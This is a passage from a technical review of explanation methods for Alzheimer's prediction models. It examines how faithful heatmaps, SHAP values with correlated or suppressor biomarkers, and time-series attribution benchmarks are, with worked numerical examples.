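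Artificial lesions provide a more exact answer. *EXACT* (2024) describes a benchmark that adds three to five bright spots to each brain scan, using scans from 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. The spots in an image are either all round or all irregular, and a network has to classify them by shape. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same benchmark and treats the pixels in the spots as the correct attribution. The spots resemble the white matter damage common in ageing brains, but they are much easier to see than the gradual shrinkage of Alzheimer's disease.

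Siegel and colleagues changed the task rather than the scans. They used about 45,000 brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. One task was to predict the volume of the caudate, a structure deep in the brain. A network could estimate this from head size or from other regions that shrink with age, so they used regression to remove the part of the volume that other brain measurements could predict. They then trained the network to predict what was left. When they deleted the target region from the scans, the network's predictions became almost worthless.

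Any relevance outside the caudate should therefore be an attribution error. Across a series of such tasks, Grad-CAM often missed the target. LRP often highlighted unrelated regions, particularly near strong contrasts such as the ventricle borders. SmoothGrad located the target most reliably. The ranking was reversed on ordinary photographs, which suggests that methods tuned on photographs may not transfer to brain scans.

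Deleting the target shows that the network needed it, but not that the network used nothing else. To predict a volume adjusted for the rest of the brain, a network might also measure other regions and subtract their influence. Those regions would be suppressor variables, which are inputs unrelated to the outcome that a model uses to cancel noise in another input. Relevance on them would be faithful, because the network would be using them. But this probably does not explain most of LRP's extra regions, since SmoothGrad highlighted little outside the target in the same networks.

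The result casts doubt on many published maps, since LRP produced most of the Alzheimer's heatmaps in the previous section. It also affects the skull-stripping study by Tinauer and colleagues, who used the positive-weight rule. Siegel and colleagues suspect that this rule shifts relevance towards high-contrast borders, so some of the relevance at the edge of the brain may come from LRP itself. The accuracy on black-and-white scans does not depend on LRP and is the study's stronger evidence.

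SmoothGrad is not a complete replacement because, like the plain gradient, it measures sensitivity rather than contributions. The simplest form of LRP, which multiplies each voxel by its gradient, also did well, so the problem seems to lie in particular LRP rules rather than the whole approach.

### Randomising the network

An older test does not require a known answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of photograph classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards. If a heatmap hardly changes, it depends little on what the network learned. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the heatmaps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

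When the network's weights were made random, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed at all. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values soon lost any relation to the original, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible, so a viewer could easily mistake the map for a real explanation. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which involves no trained network, produces similar images.

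These results help explain why Böhle and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave similar maps for patients and controls. They also make it hard to credit the classifier for guided backpropagation's score of 0.541 in the ICAM-reg comparison, since a method can pick out brain structures without using what a network has learned about them. Leonardsen and colleagues ran a related check on dementia scans. LRP maps from a random network still had a correlation of 0.40 with the known pattern of disease, compared with 0.64 for the trained network.

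Later papers questioned how much the test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that some of the results reflect the test images rather than the methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises randomising from the output backwards. Even a method that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would pass. Grad-CAM passed but did badly on the brain scans used by Siegel and colleagues.

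A harder test is to compare two trained networks that rely on different things. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, did this with photographs of cats and dogs. For one group of networks, they put a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped to identify dogs. For a second group, they put it on half of the dogs and half of the cats. The first group's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, which shows that these networks had learned to use it.

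The heatmaps barely reflected this difference. All five methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of LRP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in both groups. Whether a photograph had a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been useful in training explained 2 to 3 per cent. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly follow whatever stands out in the image.

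They discarded the signs of the attributions, the part of integrated gradients that changed most under randomisation, and did not test SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Images of cats and dogs are also very different from MRI scans. Still, the edge of a skull-stripped brain and a bright artificial lesion both stand out in a scan, and a method could highlight either for that reason alone. Benchmarks with visible lesions may therefore overstate how well the methods work.

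### What heatmaps can catch

Heatmaps are most useful for finding gross errors that nobody thought to look for. For example, the bright scalps in the 2022 study gave Tinauer and colleagues a specific suspicion. Anyone can check it by removing or altering the scalp and measuring how the predictions change, without having to trust the heatmap.

A map with no such warning signs is much less informative. In the watermark experiment, a missing watermark was as useful to the first group of networks as a visible one, because it suggested a cat. But on photographs without a watermark, the maps showed only average importance in the area where it would have appeared. Someone checking those maps would not have noticed that the networks had learned a shortcut.

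A heatmap can accurately show that a network used a region affected by the disease and still not reveal a serious fault. In the training data of Martin and colleagues, the people with Alzheimer's were 73.5 years old on average, and the cognitively normal people were 68.3. Many of the maps highlighted the ventricles, which expand in dementia but also in normal ageing. The networks may have been detecting disease, age or both, and the maps would look the same in each case. Testing the networks on patients and healthy people of the same age would help to distinguish these possibilities.

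## How credit is divided among biomarkers

Researchers most often use Shapley values to explain models that take a table of biomarkers instead of a scan. In the amyloid and tau example, this meant adding the two biomarkers in both possible orders and averaging the results. The same procedure works for any number of inputs, but researchers must choose what the model receives in place of the inputs not yet added. When biomarkers are correlated, as many are in Alzheimer's disease, that choice can completely change the explanation of a patient's forecast.

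### The Shapley formula and SHAP

Let v(S) be the model's output when it knows only the inputs in the set S. For a model with d inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

φ(j) = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The second is the change in the output when j joins S. With three inputs, j comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third, and last in a third. The values for all the inputs add up to the difference between the patient's forecast and the output when no inputs are known, which is usually the average forecast for some group.

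An exact calculation is rarely possible. The network that Hrusanov and colleagues built has 132 inputs, which form more than 10³⁹ different sets. A trained network also can't usually accept a record with most of its values blank. SHAP therefore estimates the values. Kernel SHAP, a version that works with any model, has three steps:

1. It draws a sample of sets.
2. For each set, it keeps the patient's values for the inputs in the set and takes the rest from other people, known as the background sample. It runs the model on many of these hybrid records and averages the outputs to estimate v(S).
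3. It fits a linear model that predicts v(S) from which inputs were in the set, giving most weight to sets that contain almost none or almost all of the inputs. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

The background sample plays the part of the reference input, so the contributions depend on who is in it.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is easy to confuse with SHAP because both produce a ranked list of biomarkers. To calculate it for tau, one shuffles the tau values among the patients, reruns the model and measures how much accuracy falls. The result is one number for the whole cohort. The ablation by Nguyen and colleagues was similar but replaced each variable with its average.

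The two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For example, a rare mutation could dominate the forecasts for the few people who carry it but have almost no permutation importance.

Researchers often rank biomarkers by their average absolute SHAP value over a cohort. This average measures how far each biomarker moves the forecasts, whereas permutation importance measures how much it improves them. If a network has overfitted to a useless input, that input can move the forecasts a lot without improving them.

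### When two biomarkers are correlated

Suppose a model calculates a patient's risk as −2H, where H is hippocampal volume, measured in standard deviations from the cohort average. The model also receives E, the thickness of the entorhinal cortex, but does not use it. The entorhinal cortex is next to the hippocampus and shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease. H and E have a correlation of 0.9. A patient who is one standard deviation below average on both measures has a risk score of 2.

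Dividing this score requires the model's output when only E is given. SHAP usually fills in H from the background sample, regardless of the patient's E. The average H is 0, so the output is 0. The alternative is to condition on E by filling in H from people whose E is also −1. Their average H is −0.9, so the output is 1.8.

| Inputs known | Output with independent replacement | Output with conditioning |
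|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| H only | 2 | 2 |
| E only | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

With independent replacement, H adds 2 whether it comes first or second, so it gets 2 and E gets 0. With conditioning, H adds 2 if it comes first but only 0.2 if it comes after E, for an average of 1.1. E adds 1.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after H, for an average of 0.9.

Independent replacement shows what the model does with each input. A hospital could use it to learn that the forecasts would not change if it stopped measuring entorhinal thickness. Conditioning shows how much each input reveals about the forecast. A doctor with only the entorhinal measurement could anticipate most of this patient's score.

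Researchers disagree about which version should be the standard. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain that Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, proposed conditioning but approximated it with independent replacement to save computation. Aas and colleagues later developed a way to estimate the conditional version. Janzing and colleagues argued that conditioning is flawed and that independent replacement is correct in principle.

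The main objection to independent replacement is that it tests the model on combinations of measurements that almost never occur in real people. If both measurements follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent of the hybrid records that keep this patient's H of −1 will have an E above +1. Among real people with a hippocampus this small, fewer than one in 100,000 would have an entorhinal cortex that thick. These records do no harm if the model ignores E, but a deep network has not been trained on such records, so its output for them could be almost anything.

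Conditioning avoids creating impossible patients, but it credits E with 0.9 even though the model does not use E. The credit also depends on the cohort. If the correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.9, H would get 1.5 and E would get 0.5 for the same model and patient. The method also has to learn how every biomarker depends on every combination of the others, which is difficult with a few hundred incomplete records. Independent replacement is more faithful for checking what a model computes, provided that someone also checks how the model behaves on the strange records that replacement creates.

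Retraining is also a problem here, as it was for the heatmaps of Dyrba and colleagues. One network may rely on H and an equally accurate one on E, so a faithful ranking changes from one to the other. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and they checked the proof by computer. For a collinear pair, they write, ranking "reduces to a coin flip". They propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. The average is more stable, but it describes the whole ensemble and may not fit the one network that a clinic uses.

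### Suppressor variables

Correlation can also give credit to an input that has nothing to do with the disease. People with larger heads have larger brains, so a small brain volume can mean either atrophy or a small head. In simplified form,

measured volume = head size − atrophy

with each quantity measured from its average. The best model of atrophy is then head size minus measured volume. It gives head size as much weight as volume, although head size is unrelated to atrophy. That makes head size a suppressor variable.

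The table shows two patients with the same measured volume. The conditional figures assume that head size and atrophy vary equally and follow bell curves.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Head size | +1 | −1 |
| Measured volume | −1 | −1 |
| Forecast atrophy | 2 | 0 |
| Head size's contribution, independent replacement | +1 | −1 |
| Volume's contribution, independent replacement | +1 | +1 |
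| Head size's contribution, conditioning | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Volume's contribution, conditioning | +1.25 | +0.25 |

Patient A has lost tissue, while patient B just has a small head. Independent replacement gives head size a credit of +1 in patient A's forecast. This is faithful to the model, which does add head size, but a doctor could easily read it as evidence that large heads are a risk factor, which is false in this example. Conditioning reduces the credit but doesn't remove it.

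Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, alerted brain-imaging researchers to this problem. In one of their examples, a classifier distinguishes two experimental conditions using two measurement channels. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct answer and the second only 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

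For linear models, they replace each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output, and call the result an activation pattern. In the head size example, the output is atrophy, which does not vary with head size, so head size gets zero. But the pattern describes a whole cohort, so it would not explain why patients A and B got different forecasts.

Wilming and colleagues extended the analysis to modern attribution methods. They derived mathematically how each method behaves in a simple two-input problem where one input is a suppressor. Both versions of SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and permutation importance gave the suppressor some credit. Activation patterns and a few other methods that account for correlations in the training data gave it none. Tests that delete an input and measure the loss of accuracy also mark a suppressor as important, because the model is less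 accurate without it.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues conclude that popular explanation methods are unfit for checking models, discovering risk factors or choosing treatments. They argue that a method should credit an input only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. That requirement is sensible for finding risk factors, but it would be a mistake for describing a model. Applied to patient A's forecast, it would leave out head size, which is half of the calculation. This problem also has little to do with explaining networks after training, because it arises even in the head size model, which is linear and has exact contributions.

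Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the outcome. Head size, for instance, differs between men and women, and Alzheimer's disease is more common in women. The contribution from head size could then include both a correction to the volume and a little information about risk, and the SHAP value would not separate them.

### The impossibility theorem

A biomarker's SHAP value need not show how the model would respond if that biomarker changed, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the forecast and the reference forecast. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are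 the sums of theirs. The model must also come from a moderately rich class, one that allows enough different shapes of function, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

Under these conditions, using the attributions to infer the model's behaviour can be no better than random guessing. A case with one biomarker shows why. Suppose the patient's tau is 40 and the reference is 25, and compare two models by how many points tau adds to the forecast at each level:

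| Tau | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 2 | 5 |
| 38 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 40 (patient) | 3 | 3 |

Any complete method gives tau a contribution of +3 in both models, because tau is the only input and the forecast is 3 points above the reference. But if tau fell from 40 to 38, the forecast would fall by 0.4 in model 1 and rise by 0.8 in model 2, so nobody could tell from the +3 alone whether the forecast would rise or fall.

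Despite the theorem, the +3 is still a correct account of the difference between this patient and the reference. The theorem shows that completeness and linearity cannot guarantee that attributions won't mislead, though it does not show that attributions mislead in every network. In a model known to be linear, one can divide the contribution by the distance from the reference (3 ÷ 15 = 0.2) and use the result to predict the effect of any change. For a network, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, to find the forecast at a tau of 38, one can enter 38 and run the model.

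### Do the rankings hold up across tasks?

Guillén and Frias-Martinez (2026), in *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer's Disease*, tested whether SHAP ranks inputs consistently when the task changes. Using NACC records, they trained four models to recognise a person's current diagnosis and four to predict it four years after the first visit. All eight were collections of decision trees, not deep networks. They compared the rankings from each pair of models, using SHAP and a second measure that they describe as permutation importance.

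| Groups to separate | Correlation between diagnosis and prognosis, SHAP | The same, permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and Alzheimer's | 0.91 | −0.26 |
| Normal and MCI | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| MCI and Alzheimer's | 0.87 | −0.60 |
| All three | 0.61 | 0.93 |

The abstract describes SHAP's consistency as high, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.94, but omits the 0.39 for normal and MCI. The second measure shows the most agreement where SHAP shows the least, and disagreement where SHAP's rankings are nearly identical. Some of the second measure's correlations probably use only a few shared inputs and may be unreliable, but they hardly support a general claim that the explanations are stable.

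The rankings also varied with the stage of disease. Among the prognostic models, the SHAP ranking for separating normal people from those with Alzheimer's correlated at −0.14 with the ranking for separating normal people from those with MCI. Guillén and Frias-Martinez attribute this to the weak and varied signs of early decline. They may be right, but a forecast would also be most useful during early decline.

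High consistency between diagnosis and prognosis is unsurprising. Guillén and Frias-Martinez note that the models predict future status mainly from how impaired people already are. The leading inputs were ratings of memory, judgement, orientation and attention, which would rank highly in both tasks.

Inputs labelled "genetic" received 35 per cent of the total credit in the three-way prognostic model. By the paper's own description, several of these record whether a genetics consortium holds data on the person, and they have names like "adc 7" and "exome1" that look like batch codes. Their contribution may reflect when someone joined the study more than their genes. SHAP is useful for finding oddities like this, although someone has to look up what the inputs mean.

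### Four features in three cohorts

*Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues, 2026) compared biomarker rankings across cohorts as well as models. Its transformer, NITROGEN, skips missing values instead of filling them in, so it avoids giving credit to measurements that nobody made. It also uses other patients' records, so part of a prediction can come from their data, which a biomarker ranking does not show.

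NITROGEN and six other models were trained on ADNI and tested without retraining on OASIS-3, an American cohort, and AIBL, an Australian one. The main task was to separate people with Alzheimer's from normal people, which is diagnosis rather than forecasting. The AUCs were 0.91 to 0.94 on ADNI and 0.90 to 0.92 on AIBL, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on OASIS-3, which has fewer people with Alzheimer's.

Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues then ranked the inputs by permutation importance. Only four were in the top 30 for all seven models in all three cohorts: age, APOE4, and the thickness of the cortex at the left and right temporal poles, the front tips of the temporal lobes. Because these four ranked highly in all 21 combinations, they are unlikely to be accidents of one model or dataset, but they are not necessarily the most important signs of the disease. When regions shrink together, a model can use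 one in place of another, as in the ablation of the minimalRNN, so all of them may score too low to reach the list.

Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues next ran a sufficiency test to see whether the selected features were enough by themselves. They repeated the selection with stricter rules, on people whom they then left out of the test. This time only APOE4 and one left temporal pole measurement were selected. They marked all other MRI measurements as missing and ran the trained models again, first with the non-imaging data still available and then with only the temporal pole measurement.

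| Inputs kept | AUC, ADNI | AUC, AIBL | AUC, OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90–0.92 | – | – |
| Temporal pole and non-imaging data | 0.76–0.80 | 0.57–0.81 | 0.59–0.69 |
| Temporal pole only | 0.76–0.77 | 0.83–0.87 | – |

The last row leaves out the random forest, whose AUC fell to between 0.41 and 0.57. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues write that the temporal pole and the non-imaging data together recover most of the full performance. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the figure for ADNI is about two-thirds of the way from chance to the full result. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues did not test the non-imaging data alone, so it is unclear how much the temporal pole added.

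The temporal pole alone was enough to rank people fairly well, but most of the models, including NITROGEN, gave everyone the same diagnosis when it was their only input. This may be partly because their training data included few records with so much missing. Retraining them on the temporal pole alone would help settle this.

They also used the importance scores to make the model less confident when an important type of data was missing. Withholding the most uncertain predictions then raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, with 86 per cent of predictions kept. Without the adjustment, the gain was 3.1 points, with 88 per cent kept. The adjusted version withheld slightly more predictions, which could account for some of the difference.

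### Circular predictors

An attribution can be plausible and faithful yet reveal almost nothing about disease if the input helped to define the outcome. In *MMSE-Based Dementia Prediction*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on 164 people to recognise normal cognition, MCI or dementia from their 19 MMSE item scores and total score. SHAP ranked immediate memory, calculation and drawing highest, which they take as evidence that the model learned patterns consistent with clinical judgement.

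Jung and colleagues do not explain how doctors made the diagnoses, but MMSE scores very probably played a part. They report totals below 20 for the 44 people with dementia and from 21 to 25 for the 42 with MCI. If that is accurate, two cut-offs on the total would separate the groups almost perfectly. The network did worse. The paper reports an accuracy of 90 per cent, but its table of correct and incorrect classifications shows 73 right out of 90, or 81 per cent. The SHAP values here mostly explain how a network approximates a scoring rule.

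Including the total alongside the items also makes the ranking arbitrary. A network that uses only the total and one that adds up the 19 items would make identical predictions for every real patient, but SHAP with independent replacement would give all the credit to the total in the first network and all to the items in the second.

Predicting a future diagnosis rather than a current one reduces circularity but doesn't remove it. A diagnosis of dementia three years from now will depend partly on cognitive tests, and today's scores on the same tests are the best predictors of those later scores. A model that gives today's scores most of the credit may be accurate, but a neurologist may learn nothing new from it. Biomarkers such as tau are less exposed to this problem, provided that the doctors who make the later diagnosis do not see the biomarker results.

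### Why a contribution is not a treatment effect

An input can contribute a great deal to a forecast without being a useful target for treatment, as with ventricle volume. The head size model provides a simpler example. If new scanner software added 1 unit to every measured volume, every forecast of atrophy would fall by 1, even though no one's brain had changed. Coaching a patient to do better on the MMSE would likewise make many forecasts more favorable without slowing the disease. Measured volume and test scores are effects of the disease, not causes. Haufe and colleagues (2024) make the same point about symptoms, and add that changing a suppressor would not affect the real outcome either.

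Even for a biomarker that drives the disease, the contribution would probably be the wrong size as an estimate of what treatment would achieve. A drug that lowered tau might also slow the loss of hippocampal volume, but SHAP counts that benefit under hippocampal volume instead of tau. The drug might also work only if given years earlier, or harm patients in a way that none of the inputs measures. Conditioning on correlated inputs does not help, because it reflects which biomarkers occur together, not which one causes the other. In the earlier example, it gave entorhinal thickness a contribution of 0.9, even though changing that thickness, in the record or in the brain, would not change the model's forecast.

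Estimating a treatment's effect requires either a trial or defensible assumptions about which biomarkers cause which. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues showing that observational data alone cannot generally supply those assumptions, however many patients are included.

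## How credit is divided among visits

Scoring every biomarker at every visit is harder than scoring each biomarker once. Two measurements of the same hippocampus a year apart are usually even more similar than measurements of the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex. A model may also use the change between visits instead of either measurement alone. Scoring by visit therefore raises separate questions about which visit's data mattered, when the forecast changed, and whether the model responded to a biomarker's level or its rate of change.

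### A shrinking hippocampus

Suppose a model's risk score is the fall in the volume of one hippocampus between two visits:

risk = volume at visit 1 − volume at visit 2

A linear model predicts risk from a patient's volume at two visits, with a weight of +1 for visit 1 and −1 for visit 2. The patient's volume falls from 3.2 to 2.8 cm³, so the risk is 3.2 − 2.8 = 0.4. The reference is a person with a volume of 3.5 cm³ at both visits, whose risk is 0. Relative to this reference, visit 1 contributes 3.2 − 3.5 = −0.3, and visit 2 contributes −(2.8 − 3.5) = +0.7.

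These contributions are exact, but visit 1 looks protective even though the hippocampus was already small. Visit 1 lowers the score only because a smaller starting volume makes the later decline smaller. A doctor who saw the −0.3 might take the first scan as good news, when the finding that matters is the decline between the scans.

The next table compares this model with one that uses only the latest volume (risk = 3.5 − latest volume). For the shift at visit 2, the starting assumption in both models is that the volume will stay at 3.2.

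| | Decline model | Latest-volume model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Contributions of visit 1 and visit 2 | −0.3 and +0.7 | 0 and +0.7 |
| Shift in the forecast when visit 2 arrives | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Contributions of first volume and change since then | 0 and +0.4 | +0.3 and +0.4 |
| Contributions of latest volume and change before it | 0 and +0.4 | +0.7 and 0 |

Both models give visit 2 a contribution of +0.7, and both forecasts rise by 0.4 when that visit is added, so neither number is enough to tell which model responds to decline. Re-expressing the two volumes as a level and a change gives a sensible explanation of the decline model, but the explanation of the other model depends on which volume is used as the level. In the last two rows, the change contributes 0.4 to the other model's forecast if the level is the first volume and nothing if it is the latest.

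*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) extends integrated gradients to any smooth, reversible transformation of a time series, such as a split into trend and seasonal variation. The analyst still has to choose the transformation. A simpler check is to raise both of the patient's volumes by 0.3 and run each model again. The decline model's risk stays at 0.4, while the other model's falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

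### What the main methods compute

Integrated gradients treats each biomarker at each visit as a separate input. The reference for a time series is usually zero throughout, which is the cohort average when the data are standardised. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) object in *TIMING* that the path from the reference to the patient scales every visit at once. Halfway along the path, the volumes above would be 3.35 and 3.15, so the method never tests a record in which one visit is normal and the other is not.

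Their method, TIMING, keeps randomly chosen stretches of the record at their actual values while the rest moves along the path, and averages the results. The contributions then no longer add up to the full change. In the earlier amyloid and tau example, integrated gradients gave 7 and 6, which total the full change of 13. If each biomarker stays at its actual value half the time while the other moves, amyloid gets 8.5 and tau gets 7.5, a total of 16. On intensive care records, TIMING worked best with stretches of 10 to 48 time steps, but few people with MCI have ten visits.

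*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes several other methods for time series. One of them, TimeSHAP, calculates Shapley values for whole visits or for a biomarker's whole history. Three visits form only eight sets, so an exact calculation is easy. In the decline model, scoring by visit still gives −0.3 and +0.7 if the background is 3.5 at both visits. Scoring the whole history of hippocampal volume gives +0.4, which has the right sign but doesn't show timing.

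FIT estimates when the forecast changed by comparing the prediction after a new observation with the prediction the model would have made if that value had been typical for this patient. A second network, trained to generate realistic values, supplies the typical value. If this network generates a volume of 3.1 for visit 2, and the decline model would have predicted a risk of 0.1 from that volume, then the actual volume of 2.8 shifts the predicted risk by 0.3. A decline that was easy to predict therefore gets little credit, even if the forecast depends on it. WinIT extends FIT by adding up an observation's effects over a window of later predictions, which allows for delayed effects.

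Dynamask learns a mask, which gives every biomarker at every time step a number near 0 or 1, and a penalty keeps the number of selected values small. Dynamask replaces masked values with a blurred version of the series. If a volume fell from 3.2 to 2.8 between two visits and blurring replaced either value with their average of 3.0, the fall would shrink from 0.4 to 0.2, so the two visits would look equally important. FIT, WinIT and Dynamask all measure the size of an effect but not its direction.

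### Records that no patient could have

Many methods remove a visit by replacing its values with zeros or cohort averages. Suppose the cohort averages are 73.0 years for age and 0.5 for the number of APOE4 copies. Masking the invented patient's visit at month 31 would then make the patient slightly younger than at month 13 and lower the APOE4 count by half a copy. In the decline model, masking visit 2 makes the hippocampus appear to grow from 3.2 to 3.5. As with SHAP's hybrid records, a large change in the forecast may be due to these impossible values rather than the importance of the visit.

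The generators in FIT and WinIT reduce this problem, but they must learn what a realistic visit looks like from the same small, incomplete cohorts. *TimeSliver* (2026) tests attributions by masking all but the highest-ranked time points in both the training and test data, then retraining four kinds of network. The retrained networks are therefore tested on the same kind of masked records they were trained on but, as in other retraining tests, they may not rely on the same inputs as the original network.

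If a model accepts any number of visits, the analyst can delete the visit altogether. Patients do miss appointments, so the shortened record is believable. The analyst must also recalculate any inputs that depended on the deleted visit, such as the change since baseline.

### The 2020 benchmark

The best-known early test of these methods is *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, by Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020). They created 70 artificial datasets, most with 50 features over 50 time steps, and knew which features carried the signal and when. In most datasets, they added a constant to those values for one class and subtracted it for the other. They then applied ten attribution methods to recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks that classified the data with over 95 per cent accuracy.

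The methods often found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every feature there, including those with no signal. For a patient, this would be like correctly identifying the visit at month 13 but crediting every test done that day. The type of network affected the results more than the attribution method did. With LSTMs, masking the highest-ranked values reduced accuracy about as much as masking values at random. The maps improved when Ismail and colleagues rearranged the data into a single long series, so they blamed the combination of time and features, although they could not explain the exact mechanism.

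Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, has two steps:

1. Mask each time step in turn and measure how much the whole attribution map changes.
2. For the time steps with large changes, mask individual features and measure the change in the map again. The final score is the product of the two measurements.

For a convolutional network, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from the plain gradient's 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. These gains are useful but far from solving the problem. The scores also lose their sign, and they measure changes in the attribution map rather than changes in the forecast. *WinTSR* (2024) later adapted the idea to windows of time and tested it on newer networks, including forecasting models.

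### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Jang and colleagues argue that earlier tests favoured the wrong methods. Those tests typically delete all the highest-ranked points at once, which lets positive and negative contributions cancel. In the decline model, replacing both volumes with 3.5 changes the risk by 0.4. Replacing visit 2 first and then visit 1 changes the risk by 0.7 and then by 0.3 in the opposite direction, and adding the sizes of these changes gives 1.0. Jang and colleagues use this cumulative measure to compare 14 methods on a GRU that predicts deaths in intensive care. The table shows some of the results.

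| Method | Cumulative change (higher is better) | Predictions unchanged after masking 20% at once (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 97.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 97.4% |
| Extrmask, a learned mask | 0.204 | 93.2% |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 97.4% |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 98.9% |
| FIT | 0.015 | 99.1% |
| ContraLSP, a learned mask | 0.013 | 92.1% |

ContraLSP ranks last on one measure and first on the other. The cumulative measure suits signed contributions better, but this version deletes points by setting them to zero, which probably favors integrated gradients because that method also uses zero as its reference. When averages replaced the deleted points, TIMING's lead over integrated gradients shrank to 0.005 (0.177 against 0.172), which is less than the standard error of 0.011.

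Other comparisons reach different conclusions. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) finds that integrated gradients marks unnecessarily large areas, while its own method, TimeX++, identifies the correct peaks in artificial data. However, TimeX++ scored only 0.027 on Jang and colleagues' cumulative measure. *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (2025) finds that the best method depends on the forecasting model. It describes ShapTime, another adaptation of SHAP, as consistently reliable but slow.

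*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* tests ShapTime on models small enough to check by hand, and ShapTime does badly. Each model uses one biomarker and two visits, and the test is how much credit visit 1 gets. The first model ignores visit 1, and the second uses both visits. The third includes visit 1 only in a term that is zero for every real record. For example, if every patient's volume fell by exactly 5 per cent between the two visits, a term measuring departures from 5 per cent would always be zero.

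| Method | Ignores visit 1 | Uses both visits | Visit 1 cancels in real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

ShapTime gives credit to a visit that the first model does not use. FIT and WinIT miss visit 1 in the second model. This second error is more worrying for Alzheimer's disease because the decline model is the same type as the second model.

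The paper also counts the nonzero scores in the last column as errors. Whether they are errors depends on how one settles the dispute about conditioning described in the previous section, since the scores are faithful to the model's formula. Under the paper's rule, an input deserves no credit if it adds nothing once the other inputs are known. In the third model's data, each visit determines the other exactly, so neither would get credit and the forecast would have no explanation.

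### PROMISE-AD and the latest visit

*PROMISE-AD* (Lyu, Hudson and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on the TADPOLE data to estimate the risk of conversion within one, two, three and five years. One model covers conversion from normal cognition to MCI (358 people, typically with four visits each), and another from MCI to dementia (661 people, typically with three visits each). For each visit, the models receive every measurement's value, its change since the first visit and its rate of change.

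Lyu and colleagues scored each of these inputs by multiplying it by its gradient. This gives the exact contribution in a linear model with a reference of zero, but in a network it has the same saturation problem as the plain gradient. Memory tests, other clinical scores and measurements of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex ranked highest. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the models used changes within each person as well as how impaired the person already was.

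The attributions can't establish this on their own, because the inputs overlap, as the MMSE total and its items do. A network could use the supplied change or calculate it by subtracting the first value from the latest one, and the credit would go to different inputs in each case. Retraining without the changes and rates is better evidence. For conversion from MCI, it lowered the share of comparable pairs that the model ranked correctly from 0.894 to 0.870, although results also varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between training runs.

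Attention weights favoured the latest visit in both models, whereas AT-Attn often gave its largest weight to a distant one. Among converters, attention was also higher for visits closer to conversion. Recent visits may well be the most informative, but several choices in the study could produce the same pattern:

- Lyu and colleagues cut each converter's history at the new diagnosis, so the latest visit is always the one closest to conversion.
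- During training, they randomly dropped 15 per cent of visits but never the latest one, which taught the model that it would always be available.
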